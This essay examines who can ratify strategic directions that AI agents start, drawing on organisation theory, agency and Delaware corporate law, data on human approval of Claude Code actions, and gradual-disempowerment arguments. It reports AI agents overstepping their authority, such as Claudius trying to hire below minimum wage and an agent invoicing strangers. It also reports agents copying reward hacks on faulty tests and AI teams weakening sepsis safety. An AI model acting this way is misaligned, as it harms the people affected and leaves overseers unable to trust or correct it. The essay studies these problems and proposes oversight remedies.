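James March, an organization theorist, described the problem in 1991. He distinguished exploration, such as search and experiment, from exploitation, which means refining what already works. Exploitation produces results sooner and more reliably, so organizations that learn from results tend to shift toward it. In March's simulation, an organization ended up knowing more when some of its members were slow to adopt its shared beliefs, because they held on to different ideas that others could learn from. Some turnover helped for a similar reason. A firm run by copies of one AI model that share a memory has no slow learners, and it gets newcomers only if someone brings in a different model or a person.

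## Who could ratify a direction that an AI agent started?

Human top managers or a board of directors could ratify a direction that an AI agent started, because they have authority over the strategy and something to lose if it goes wrong. But they would have to rely on someone else's account of that direction. An AI supervisor could read all of the agent's records, but it has only the authority that people give it and nothing of its own at stake.

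A ratifier needs the authority to make a decision binding and enough information to judge the proposal. A stake in the outcome gives the ratifier a reason to check the proposal properly. The ratifier should also be someone other than the proposal's champion.

### Top managers without middle managers

In Burgelman's account, middle managers build the case for a venture before top managers judge it. If AI agents replaced the middle managers, someone else would have to build the case.

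The agent that started the initiative could also champion it. It would know the facts and could write them up in minutes, but top managers would see only the evidence it selected. Human champions select evidence too, as the director behind Supportability presumably did. But that project also needed help from people with their own budgets, such as the design manager who paid for its engineers. Any of them could have refused, so their support gave top management some evidence that the project was worthwhile. Support from agents running on the same model might be weaker evidence, because they could agree with each other too easily.

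A middle manager's backing is also informative because it is risky. A manager who champions three failures loses credibility, so most choose carefully. An agent risks nothing by recommending 50 new businesses. A firm could partly make up for this by tracking how each agent's recommendations turn out, since an agent with 12 successes in 20 deserves more attention than one with only two. But new businesses take years to succeed or fail, and the firm would probably have switched to a newer model by then.

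Top managers could also investigate for themselves. A bookshop owner can look at the second-hand shelves and ask customers what they think. An executive whose agents run 40 warehouses can't do this for every unofficial project, so the firm might keep some middle managers to do it.

*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) presents a theoretical model of how work that only people can do could limit cuts to management. Suppose AI takes over all routine coordination, but each person a manager supervises still needs 5% of the manager's time for decisions that only a person can make. The manager can then supervise at most 20 people, however good the AI becomes. The paper assumes this minimum time per person rather than measuring it. That time could include arguing for unofficial initiatives, but a firm cutting costs might not notice this work until nobody is doing it.

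### Are firms that use AI cutting middle managers?

The best recent data show that managers make up a smaller share of staff at firms that spend heavily on AI, but their total number has not fallen. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked payments to AI vendors with workforce records for 21,559 US firms. They compared firms that had adopted AI with similar firms that adopted it later. Among the third of adopters that spent most per employee, total staff grew by about 10% over the first two years. The number of managers and more senior staff grew by about 7%, so their share of the workforce fell by 1.5 percentage points. That share rose by 0.7 percentage points among lighter spenders.

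These figures don't separate middle managers from executives. The heavy spenders also paid only about $34 per employee a month at first, far too little to suggest that agents had taken over a layer of management.

Older evidence on AI and hierarchy is mixed, and nearly all of it predates AI agents that could run an operation. In *Corporate Hierarchy*, Ewens and Giroud (2025) used online résumés to estimate that more than 3,100 US public companies had an average of ten layers of staff between 2016 and 2023. Companies that advertised more AI jobs tended to cut layers, but the result was significant only at the 10% level, and Ewens and Giroud call their tests under-powered. Tania Babina and colleagues found in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* that firms investing in AI shifted toward junior staff and away from middle and senior managers.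 However, job advertisements from 2010 to 2022 show that firms that increased their use of AI advertised more management jobs, and that these made up a larger share of their vacancies.

Surveys suggest larger changes to come. Tilo (2026) reports in *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?* that 38% of 775 leaders surveyed by the Conference Board, a business research group, expect fewer middle managers, while only 4% expect cuts among top executives. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* that about 41% of employees surveyed by the consulting firm Korn Ferry said their companies had trimmed management layers in the previous year, though this doesn't show that AI was the reason. The same Fortune article calls the flattening "far from mainstream" and says the biggest changes are at technology-forward companies.

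Early trends may also be a poor guide to later ones. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) presents another theoretical model, in which each expert supervises fewer people at first and more later. The number falls at first partly because early AI can leave inexperienced workers with more problems to pass upward.

What managers have time to do may matter more for unofficial initiatives than how many managers there are. *'Shock absorbers'* (Lin, 2026) describes a Korn Ferry survey of more than 1,300 leaders, 66% of whom expected managers to spend more time helping their teams through change than overseeing daily work. But helping a team accept a change executives chose is very different from persuading executives to accept one the team started. UC Today's *The Rise of the Megamanager* describes technology companies that want managers to produce their own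 work as well as supervise. Such managers might understand an initiative better but have less time to argue for it.

None of these studies measured whether firms with fewer managers adopt fewer initiatives from below. Ewens and Giroud found a correlation between having more layers and obtaining more patents, though other inventors don't cite those patents more often. Obtaining a patent is also different from changing strategy.

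### An AI chief executive's record

Anthropic tried an AI supervisor in Project Vend, the experiment in which an agent called Claudius ran an office shop. The supervisor, an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash, set sales targets and received Claudius's reports, so it nominally had both authority and information. Cash announced that all financial decisions needed its approval and banned profit margins under 50%.

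Cash denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but granted about eight times as many, or roughly eight out of every nine. That rate alone doesn't prove that Cash was careless, since a shop often has good reasons to refund a customer. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop money too. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of Cash, its chief executive.

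Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic says they shared many blind spots, which makes one a weaker check on the other. Suppose an agent misses one bad contract in ten. If its supervisor also misses one in ten, but independently of the agent, only one bad contract in 100 gets past both. If the supervisor misses exactly the same contracts as the agent, one in ten still gets through, the same as with no supervisor.

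The onion contract seems to be an example. Cash called the idea brilliant, which is the closest Cash came to approving a new line of business. Neither agent saw any problem with the contract, and an employee had to point out that it was illegal.

The agents may have known about the onion law, since it is a famous oddity and was probably in their model's training data, but neither agent checked. A supervisor instructed to look for legal objections before approving anything new might have found the law, even if it ran on the same model.

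Having a supervisor could also make an agent less careful. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. When someone pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone, Claudius replied that the chief executive would have to approve the job anyway.

Cash nearly lost the chief executive's job before starting it. The staff were voting on a name for the new chief executive, and an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg." A colleague claimed, without evidence, that their entire part of the organization had voted for it, and Claudius believed this. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir," Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. The people running the experiment had to take control back and give it to Cash. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI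 store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes this as the overthrow of a sitting chief executive, but in Anthropic's account Cash was only lined up for the job.

In practice, the people running Project Vend were its top management throughout. If Cash had approved a new business, they could have reversed the decision, so its approval would have been closer to a recommendation than to ratification. If an owner instead handed the whole strategy to an AI chief executive, the AI's approval would count as ratification, because the AI would be top management.

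Cash ran on 2025 models, and a current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Using a different developer's model for the supervisor could also reduce shared blind spots. But neither change would give the supervisor a stake. The owner would lose the money if a new business failed, while the supervisor would lose nothing that we know it values.

### Legal ratification is different

Lawyers also use the word "ratification," but more narrowly. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarize US common law, defines it as affirming an earlier act by someone else, which then takes effect "as if done by an agent acting with actual authority." Suppose a shop's manager may spend up to $5,000 on stock but signs a contract for $8,000. The shop doesn't have to honor the contract if the supplier had no good reason to think the manager had authority. But if the owner finds out and affirms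 it, the shop must pay as if the owner had authorized it from the start.

The owner must know what they are affirming. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of all relevant events. Under section 2314 of the California Civil Code, a person can rescind a ratification they made with imperfect knowledge of the material facts. The approval must also be specific, so a promise to stand by whatever the manager has done isn't enough. Stockholders can also approve a disloyal act by a company's managers, but only if they have full disclosure first and agree freely, according to Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine*.

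Legal ratification settles who owes what for a particular past act, while strategic ratification settles what business the firm will be in from then on. A firm may need one without the other. For example, a bookshop's official strategy is to sell new books, and its human manager is authorized to spend up to $5,000 on stock of any kind. The following acts by the manager show which kind of ratification the shop would need.

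| | Fits the official strategy | Outside the official strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **Within the manager's authority** | Ordering $3,000 of new books needs neither kind of ratification | Buying $3,000 of second-hand books needs only strategic ratification |
| **Beyond the manager's authority** | Ordering $8,000 of new books needs only legal ratification | Leasing a second shop to sell furniture needs both |

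### Who answers for what an AI agent does?

An AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons, in which one agrees to act for the other and under the other's control. *Operational Agency* (2026) says that current law treats AI as property, with no rights, duties or direct liability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which focuses on Indian law, adds that a language model can't consent to act for anyone. It predicts that courts will treat an AI system as its deployer's instrument and hold the deployer to what the system does within its scope.

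If the AI agent is an instrument, what it does within that scope is legally the firm's own act, so the firm has nothing to ratify. Top managers could then have less freedom than they have with employees. A firm can sometimes disown a contract that an employee had no authority to sign, but it might find this harder with a contract made by its own software, especially if it gave the software a bank card and a company email address.

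Even when its agents are human, a firm can't always get out of a contract that an agent made without permission. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, the contract binds the firm if something the firm said or did led the other party to reasonably believe that the agent was authorized to make it. So if the bookshop's agent orders 2,000 used books from a dealer, the owner might have to pay for them even if she decides against a second-hand section.

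An employer is also liable for wrongs that employees commit against outsiders within the scope of their employment. The Restatement excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Autonomous strategic behavior would seldom fall under this exclusion, since people who start unofficial initiatives usually mean to help the firm. It is less clear whether the rule extends to AI agents. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who staffs a company with AI agents, and notes that it could be hard to hold the founder liable for what they do.

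Courts have dealt with simpler programs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls *Quoine v B2C2* a leading authority on responsibility for algorithmic trading. In that case, a fault on the trading platform led a program to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the platform had no right to cancel the trades. The court considered what the programmer knew when writing the program to decide whether a mistake would undo the trades, because the program would always respond to the same conditions in the same way. This test fits poorly when an AI agent works out its own plan, because its programmers may never have considered that plan.

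The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concluded in July 2026 that English private law can generally deal with harm that AI causes unintentionally. But *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the taskforce left open how liability works when an agent acts autonomously over many steps, or when several AI systems contribute to the damage. An unofficial initiative by an AI agent could easily involve both situations.

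*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that agency law still helps identify problems with AI agents, although it was written for people. A human agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal any material facts the agent knows or should know. Kolt points out that it is hard to establish what an AI agent "knows," and that AI agents can already withhold information and deceive people.

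Both kinds of ratification are a problem when the owner doesn't know what the agent has done. In the Bottleneck Labs experiment, an agent selling software reviews sent invoices to 50 strangers who had ordered nothing. An owner who read only a favorable summary of that business might adopt it without learning how the agent was looking for customers. A principal may be legally able to rescind a ratification made in ignorance, but a firm that has hired staff and bought equipment for a new business can't undo the decision so easily.

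Disclosure is even harder when agents create other agents. Kolt asks whether these subagents should report only to the agent that created them or also to the human principal. Direct access to the subagents would be much better for a ratifier, because facts can get lost each time an agent summarizes another agent's work.

Kolt also discusses training AI agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, so that they ask more often. If an agent asks permission before it spends money, people can refuse, which is easier than dismantling a running business. The initiative could still be the agent's, since nobody above it had suggested the idea.

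According to the review *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), several other legal scholars want to change agency law to fit AI, but their proposals rely on the common law and leave out other legal traditions. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), computer scientists have thought carefully about how to make an agent do what its principal wants, but much less about loyalty or about the outsiders an agent deals with.

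### What must a board of directors do?

A board has the clearest authority to ratify a new direction. In Delaware, where most large US public companies are incorporated, the law puts a company's business under the direction of its board. It also requires every director to be human, so an AI system can't serve as one. Directors have a stake through their reputations, any shares they own, and their legal duties.

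Directors of Delaware companies have a duty of oversight, which the state's Court of Chancery set out in the *Caremark* case in 1996. They must try in good faith to make sure that important information reaches them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors break this duty if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they consciously ignore the one they set up. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the same court allowed a lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that a company's officers also have a duty of oversight.

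If AI agents ran a company's main operations, its board would probably need a regular way to learn about serious problems with the agents' work, such as illegal contracts. Directors wouldn't have to read the agents' records themselves or notice every unofficial project. This duty to monitor mainly concerns lawbreaking and safety, and doesn't require directors to recognize a promising new business. A plaintiff who claims directors breached it must show bad faith, which is hard to do.

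Before a board votes on a new direction, a separate duty of care requires directors to inform themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent because they had approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting. They had relied mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and had seen no written analysis of the price. Delaware has since allowed companies to excuse directors from paying damages for this kind of carelessness.

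Directors are generally protected when they rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. Delaware's statute describes these sources as people, so it is doubtful whether directors would have the same protection when relying on an AI agent's report. A cautious board would want a person to check the report and answer questions about it. In the firms Burgelman studied, that person would often have been a middle manager.

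## Would ratification remain a real decision?

Ratification could easily become a formality. People who supervise AI agents already approve nearly every small step the agents propose, though they reject whole plans much more often. A firm would probably keep real control of its direction only if its agents' proposals reached people a few at a time, before the firm had committed much to them.

A decision is real if the people making it might refuse, and if a bad proposal makes refusal more likely. Suppose a bookshop's owner approves every new line her agent suggests. She may still be deciding if all the suggestions have been good, but not if she would have approved a bad one too. Her record of approvals looks the same either way, so it is hard, even for her, to tell whether she is still deciding.

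### When do firms hand decisions to AI?

Csaszar and colleagues use a delegation ladder to describe how much authority firms give AI. The ladder follows a strategist's career from analyst to chief executive.

| Tier | Human equivalent | What the AI does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational support | Analyst | Scans markets and summarizes what it finds | People |
| Tactical recommender | Associate | Proposes options for a problem that people have defined | People |
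| Bounded operator | Unit manager | Makes recurring decisions, such as prices, within set limits | The AI, subject to audits and rules for referring matters upward |
| Strategic executive | Chief executive | Proposes or makes major moves, such as mergers | The AI, as far as the board allows |

They expect firms to delegate more as four conditions are met:

- People can score the AI's decisions credibly and repeatedly.
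- People can contain or reverse its mistakes.
- People can say what a good result is without giving the AI a measure it can game.
- People can assign responsibility for its decisions and audit them.

Csaszar and colleagues compare strategy with algorithmic trading, where competition quickly moved decisions to machines once a trusted measure showed that the machines performed better. They accept that strategy has slower feedback and vaguer goals. They would want stress tests, clear liability rules, and scorecards showing the AI's biases and appetite for risk before a board made an AI its strategic executive, but they don't list the ability to reason like a strategist as a condition.

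A new strategic direction most clearly fails the condition about scoring, because there are too few cases to score. A trading program may make thousands of trades a day, but Intel left the memory business only once. A new direction usually fails the condition about goals too, because it changes what the firm counts as a good result. Supportability, for example, looked like a cost until the support unit made it an objective.

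Whether a firm can reverse a new direction depends on how big the change was. An owner can clear a shelf of second-hand books in an afternoon, but converting a factory back could take years. The condition about responsibility is half met, since the law holds the firm and its directors responsible even if none of them examined the proposal properly.

By this reasoning, firms should be slow to hand ratification to AI, but the ladder covers only authority that firms grant on purpose. An AI that only recommends is on the second tier, but it is in effect deciding if managers accept everything it recommends. An agent on the third tier could also take a firm in a new direction through small steps that each meet all four conditions, much as the margin rule did at Intel.

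### How people approve agents' work

The best data on approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic therefore thinks they still oversee the agent, but have switched from checking every action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but people mostly stepped in over details. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and only 5% of interruptions were to change what the task required.

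People also checked complex work less. They were involved in some way in 87% of the actions that agents took on the simplest tasks through Anthropic's programming interface, and in 67% of those on complex tasks. A new line of business would involve a great many steps, and Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's data, describes a better test. Researchers had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and secretly replaced one routine request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143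 testers, or 13.6%, stopped it. The share was about 17% early in a session and 5% after more than 50 requests. An automated classifier stopped 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was about to make the classifier the default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also worked in isolated environments, where they had less to lose than people working on their own systems. Even so, a 5% refusal rate for plainly dangerous commands is very low.

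People treat plans differently. According to the same post, users reject 39% of the multi-step plans that Claude Code shows them before starting work. This suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't show that they reject the right ones or, as the post concludes, that they excel at judging overall direction. The post describes no similar test with planted bad plans. Rejecting a plan is also easier than ending an initiative that already has customers and staff.

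Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in about 400,000 sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. This division is sensible for writing software, but in a firm, decisions about how to do things can add up to a strategy, as they did at Intel.

A board that votes on a few proposals a year is more likely to become complacent because earlier proposals went well than to tire the way someone does after 50 requests in one session. *Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 study cited in the blog post, analyzed more than 11,000 reviews of code written by AI agents. As people used the agents longer, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments. Some of this may be justified trust in agents whose work was good.

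Trust is more dangerous when the board depends on an AI to point out problems. The post also describes a 1999 flight simulation by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which an automated aid failed to warn of some problems. People with the aid missed 41% of those problems, compared with 3% for people without it.

### When agents check one another

A firm could have other agents check a proposal before people see it. Project Vend's AI chief executive was a poor check on the agent below it, and two studies from November 2026 suggest that larger groups of agents have other problems.

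In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to cheat and to report a task they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents that saw the record cheated too.

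Rejecting a cheat gave little protection against copying, since most agents copied it even when the record labeled it as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Rejection may fail partly because other agents can still learn a working method from a rejected cheat.

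The acceptance rule had an effect by itself. When Vaid told single agents only that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else do it. Similarly, a firm that tells its agents it will ratify whatever makes money might get initiatives that make money in ways it would never have approved.

An objection prevented much more cheating before approval than after. When an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% cheated if the record showed that it had. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

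These results apply only partly to strategy, because an autonomous initiative isn't a cheat, and a firm usually wants other units to copy one it has ratified. But those units might also copy any rule-breaking that came with it. Suppose the agent at one branch of a bookshop chain exceeds its spending limit to open a second-hand section, and the owner ratifies the section because it sells well. Agents at other branches could treat this as permission to exceed their own limits. Even if the owner refuses to ratify the section, those agents can still learn from the shared record how to open one.

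Vaid studied only programming tasks and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents also had a target they couldn't reach honestly. The closest business equivalent is a branch that can't meet its sales target within the official strategy, where Merton's theory would also predict that people break rules.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had a safety goal and a cost goal, and no program could meet both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for those of single agents. For four other models the difference ranged from about 1 to 36 points. But in a task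 about recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points, so a model's results on one task don't show how a team will do on another.

Much of the gap in the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility. Each agent kept to its own part, so teams tested the complete program less often, noticed less of the harm it could do, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. These behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but they explained the news results less well.

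Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with power to change anyone's work, and to have the project manager write down the safety requirements first. The written requirements helped only modestly without a safety lead.

Whether a firm should be in a new business is also a question about the whole firm, and asking it may be nobody's job. Forty agents could each run part of a second-hand book business properly without any of them asking whether the owner wants one. But agents that stay within their own tasks also originate little, so teams of them should be less likely to start such a business. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models, however, and gave their teams a clear safety goal. A firm may have no similar goal for judging whether a new direction is wrong.

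### Losing control without deciding to

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a wider version of this worry. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on human work, and partly because people vote and choose what to buy. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of this influence. Competition would push firms to give AI more authority, because those that kept strict human oversight would be slower. This could happen without any AI seizing power or anyone deciding to give it up.

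Formal powers could survive the change. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still pass laws but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them, and what the existing law says. A board of directors could end up in the same position.

A firm might stop reviewing proposals for sensible reasons, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose it spends $5,000 reviewing each of 100 proposals a year, or $500,000 in all, and the reviews stop two bad proposals a year that would have cost $100,000 each. On those figures the reviews lose $300,000 a year, and a competitor that drops them gains an advantage. Now suppose the reviews would also stop a $20 million mistake about once in 20 years. That saves another $1 million a year on average, so the reviews save $700,000 a year more than they cost. But there is about a 60% chance that no such mistake comes up in the first ten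 years, and by then the firm may have stopped reviewing.

The best objection to the wider argument is that it shows power moving to fewer people, not away from people altogether. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, points out that if AI replaced all workers, income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. The few people running the leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control. If their AI systems were truthful and did what they wanted, they could ask those systems where events were heading. In this view, people as a whole would lose power only if AI was misaligned, meaning it pursued something other than what people wanted.

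According to the notes, handing decisions to a capable and well-aligned AI could also be a very good outcome, and people could respond to a gradual problem as it emerged. For example, if a shop owner's agent picks better directions for her shop than she would, she gets richer and can still dismiss the agent.

This objection is strong against the claim that everyone would lose power, but weaker against the worry about ratification. It assumes that owners can tell whether an AI deserves their trust. Checking this takes time and money, so firms that check carefully are at a competitive disadvantage. The notes' strongest version of the argument is similar. In it, companies compete to sell AI that is slightly misaligned but profitable, and most users come to prefer AI that plays down the risks.

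Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as the main force and leave out conflict. People argue over what a new technology means, organize against it and sometimes change its course, but Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. They do consider whether people would notice and resist, and they answer that firms would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. That is possible, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail.

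Resistance within a firm often comes from people whose help an initiative needs. In the support unit, the group that issued billing codes refused to create one for Customer Advocacy, which helped end the project. If agents had done the billing, they might have created the code. A firm that replaces its staff with agents can therefore lose many small refusals that nobody had thought of as part of its decision-making, so more depends on the final decision at the top.

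### What could keep the decision real?

None of the research discussed here tested a remedy on the ratification of strategy. Some remedies have had partial tests in other settings.

| Remedy | Closest test with AI agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A written official strategy | The safety requirements in Srinivasan and colleagues | Modest help alone, most reliable with a safety lead |
| A named human owner | The safety lead in the same study, which was an AI agent | Often helped, but not equally with every model |
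| Commitment thresholds | Claude Code users' responses to plans and single actions | They rejected 39% of plans and 3% of actions |
| A separate channel and budget for proposals | None | Unknown |
| An expiry date for unratified initiatives | None | Unknown |

A written official strategy lets people notice that an initiative falls outside it. Without one, top managers may not realize they have anything to ratify. But someone also has to enforce the strategy. Written rules alone weren't enough in Vaid's experiments, where every agent had instructions not to cheat.

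A named human owner would be one person who answers for an unofficial initiative and can change or stop it. That power seems to matter. In the sepsis task, neither telling every agent that it was responsible for safety nor requiring agents to refer concerns to the project manager closed the gap. A human owner who only receives reports might do no better. The blog post about rubber stamps cites Ben Green's 2022 study of 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms, which warned that oversight can mainly serve to shift blame to whoever gave approval. Someone who owns 200 initiatives would serve little purpose beyond taking that blame.

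With commitment thresholds, an agent could spend freely up to a limit, then would have to stop until a person ratified the initiative. This replaces many small approvals with a few large ones. People seem to read the large ones more carefully, though the Claude Code figures can't prove it because plans and single actions differ in too many ways. The limit should apply to total spending, because an agent that may spend $500 at a time could place 20 orders of $400 and commit $8,000 without asking anyone. It should also apply before the agent hires staff or signs a lease, while refusing would still do little harm.

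A separate channel and budget would let agents propose ideas outside the strategy instead of fitting them into ordinary operations. Other agents and staff could use the same channel to object before anyone gave approval. Companies have given human employees a similar outlet in new-venture divisions, which often didn't last. The channel would also need a limit on the number of proposals, because agents can write them with almost no effort, and a manager who receives 1,000 a month will soon treat them like permission requests.

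An expiry date would end an initiative automatically unless a person ratified it in time. This is the only one of the five remedies that still works when nobody is paying attention, because the initiative then stops instead of becoming permanent. Choosing the date is difficult. Supportability took more than a year to become an official objective, so a one-year limit could have ended it. Extensions would help, but managers could grant them out of habit too. Managers who don't want to disturb a profitable business could also let a good initiative expire without having to give a reason.

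Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because limits cost money and firms will look for ways around them. They also propose measuring the problem, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI and how much it spends unsupervised. A firm could test its own ratifiers more directly by adapting the dangerous-commands experiment. Each year it could put a few deliberately bad proposals before its directors, such as a lease at three times the market rent, and count how many they approve.
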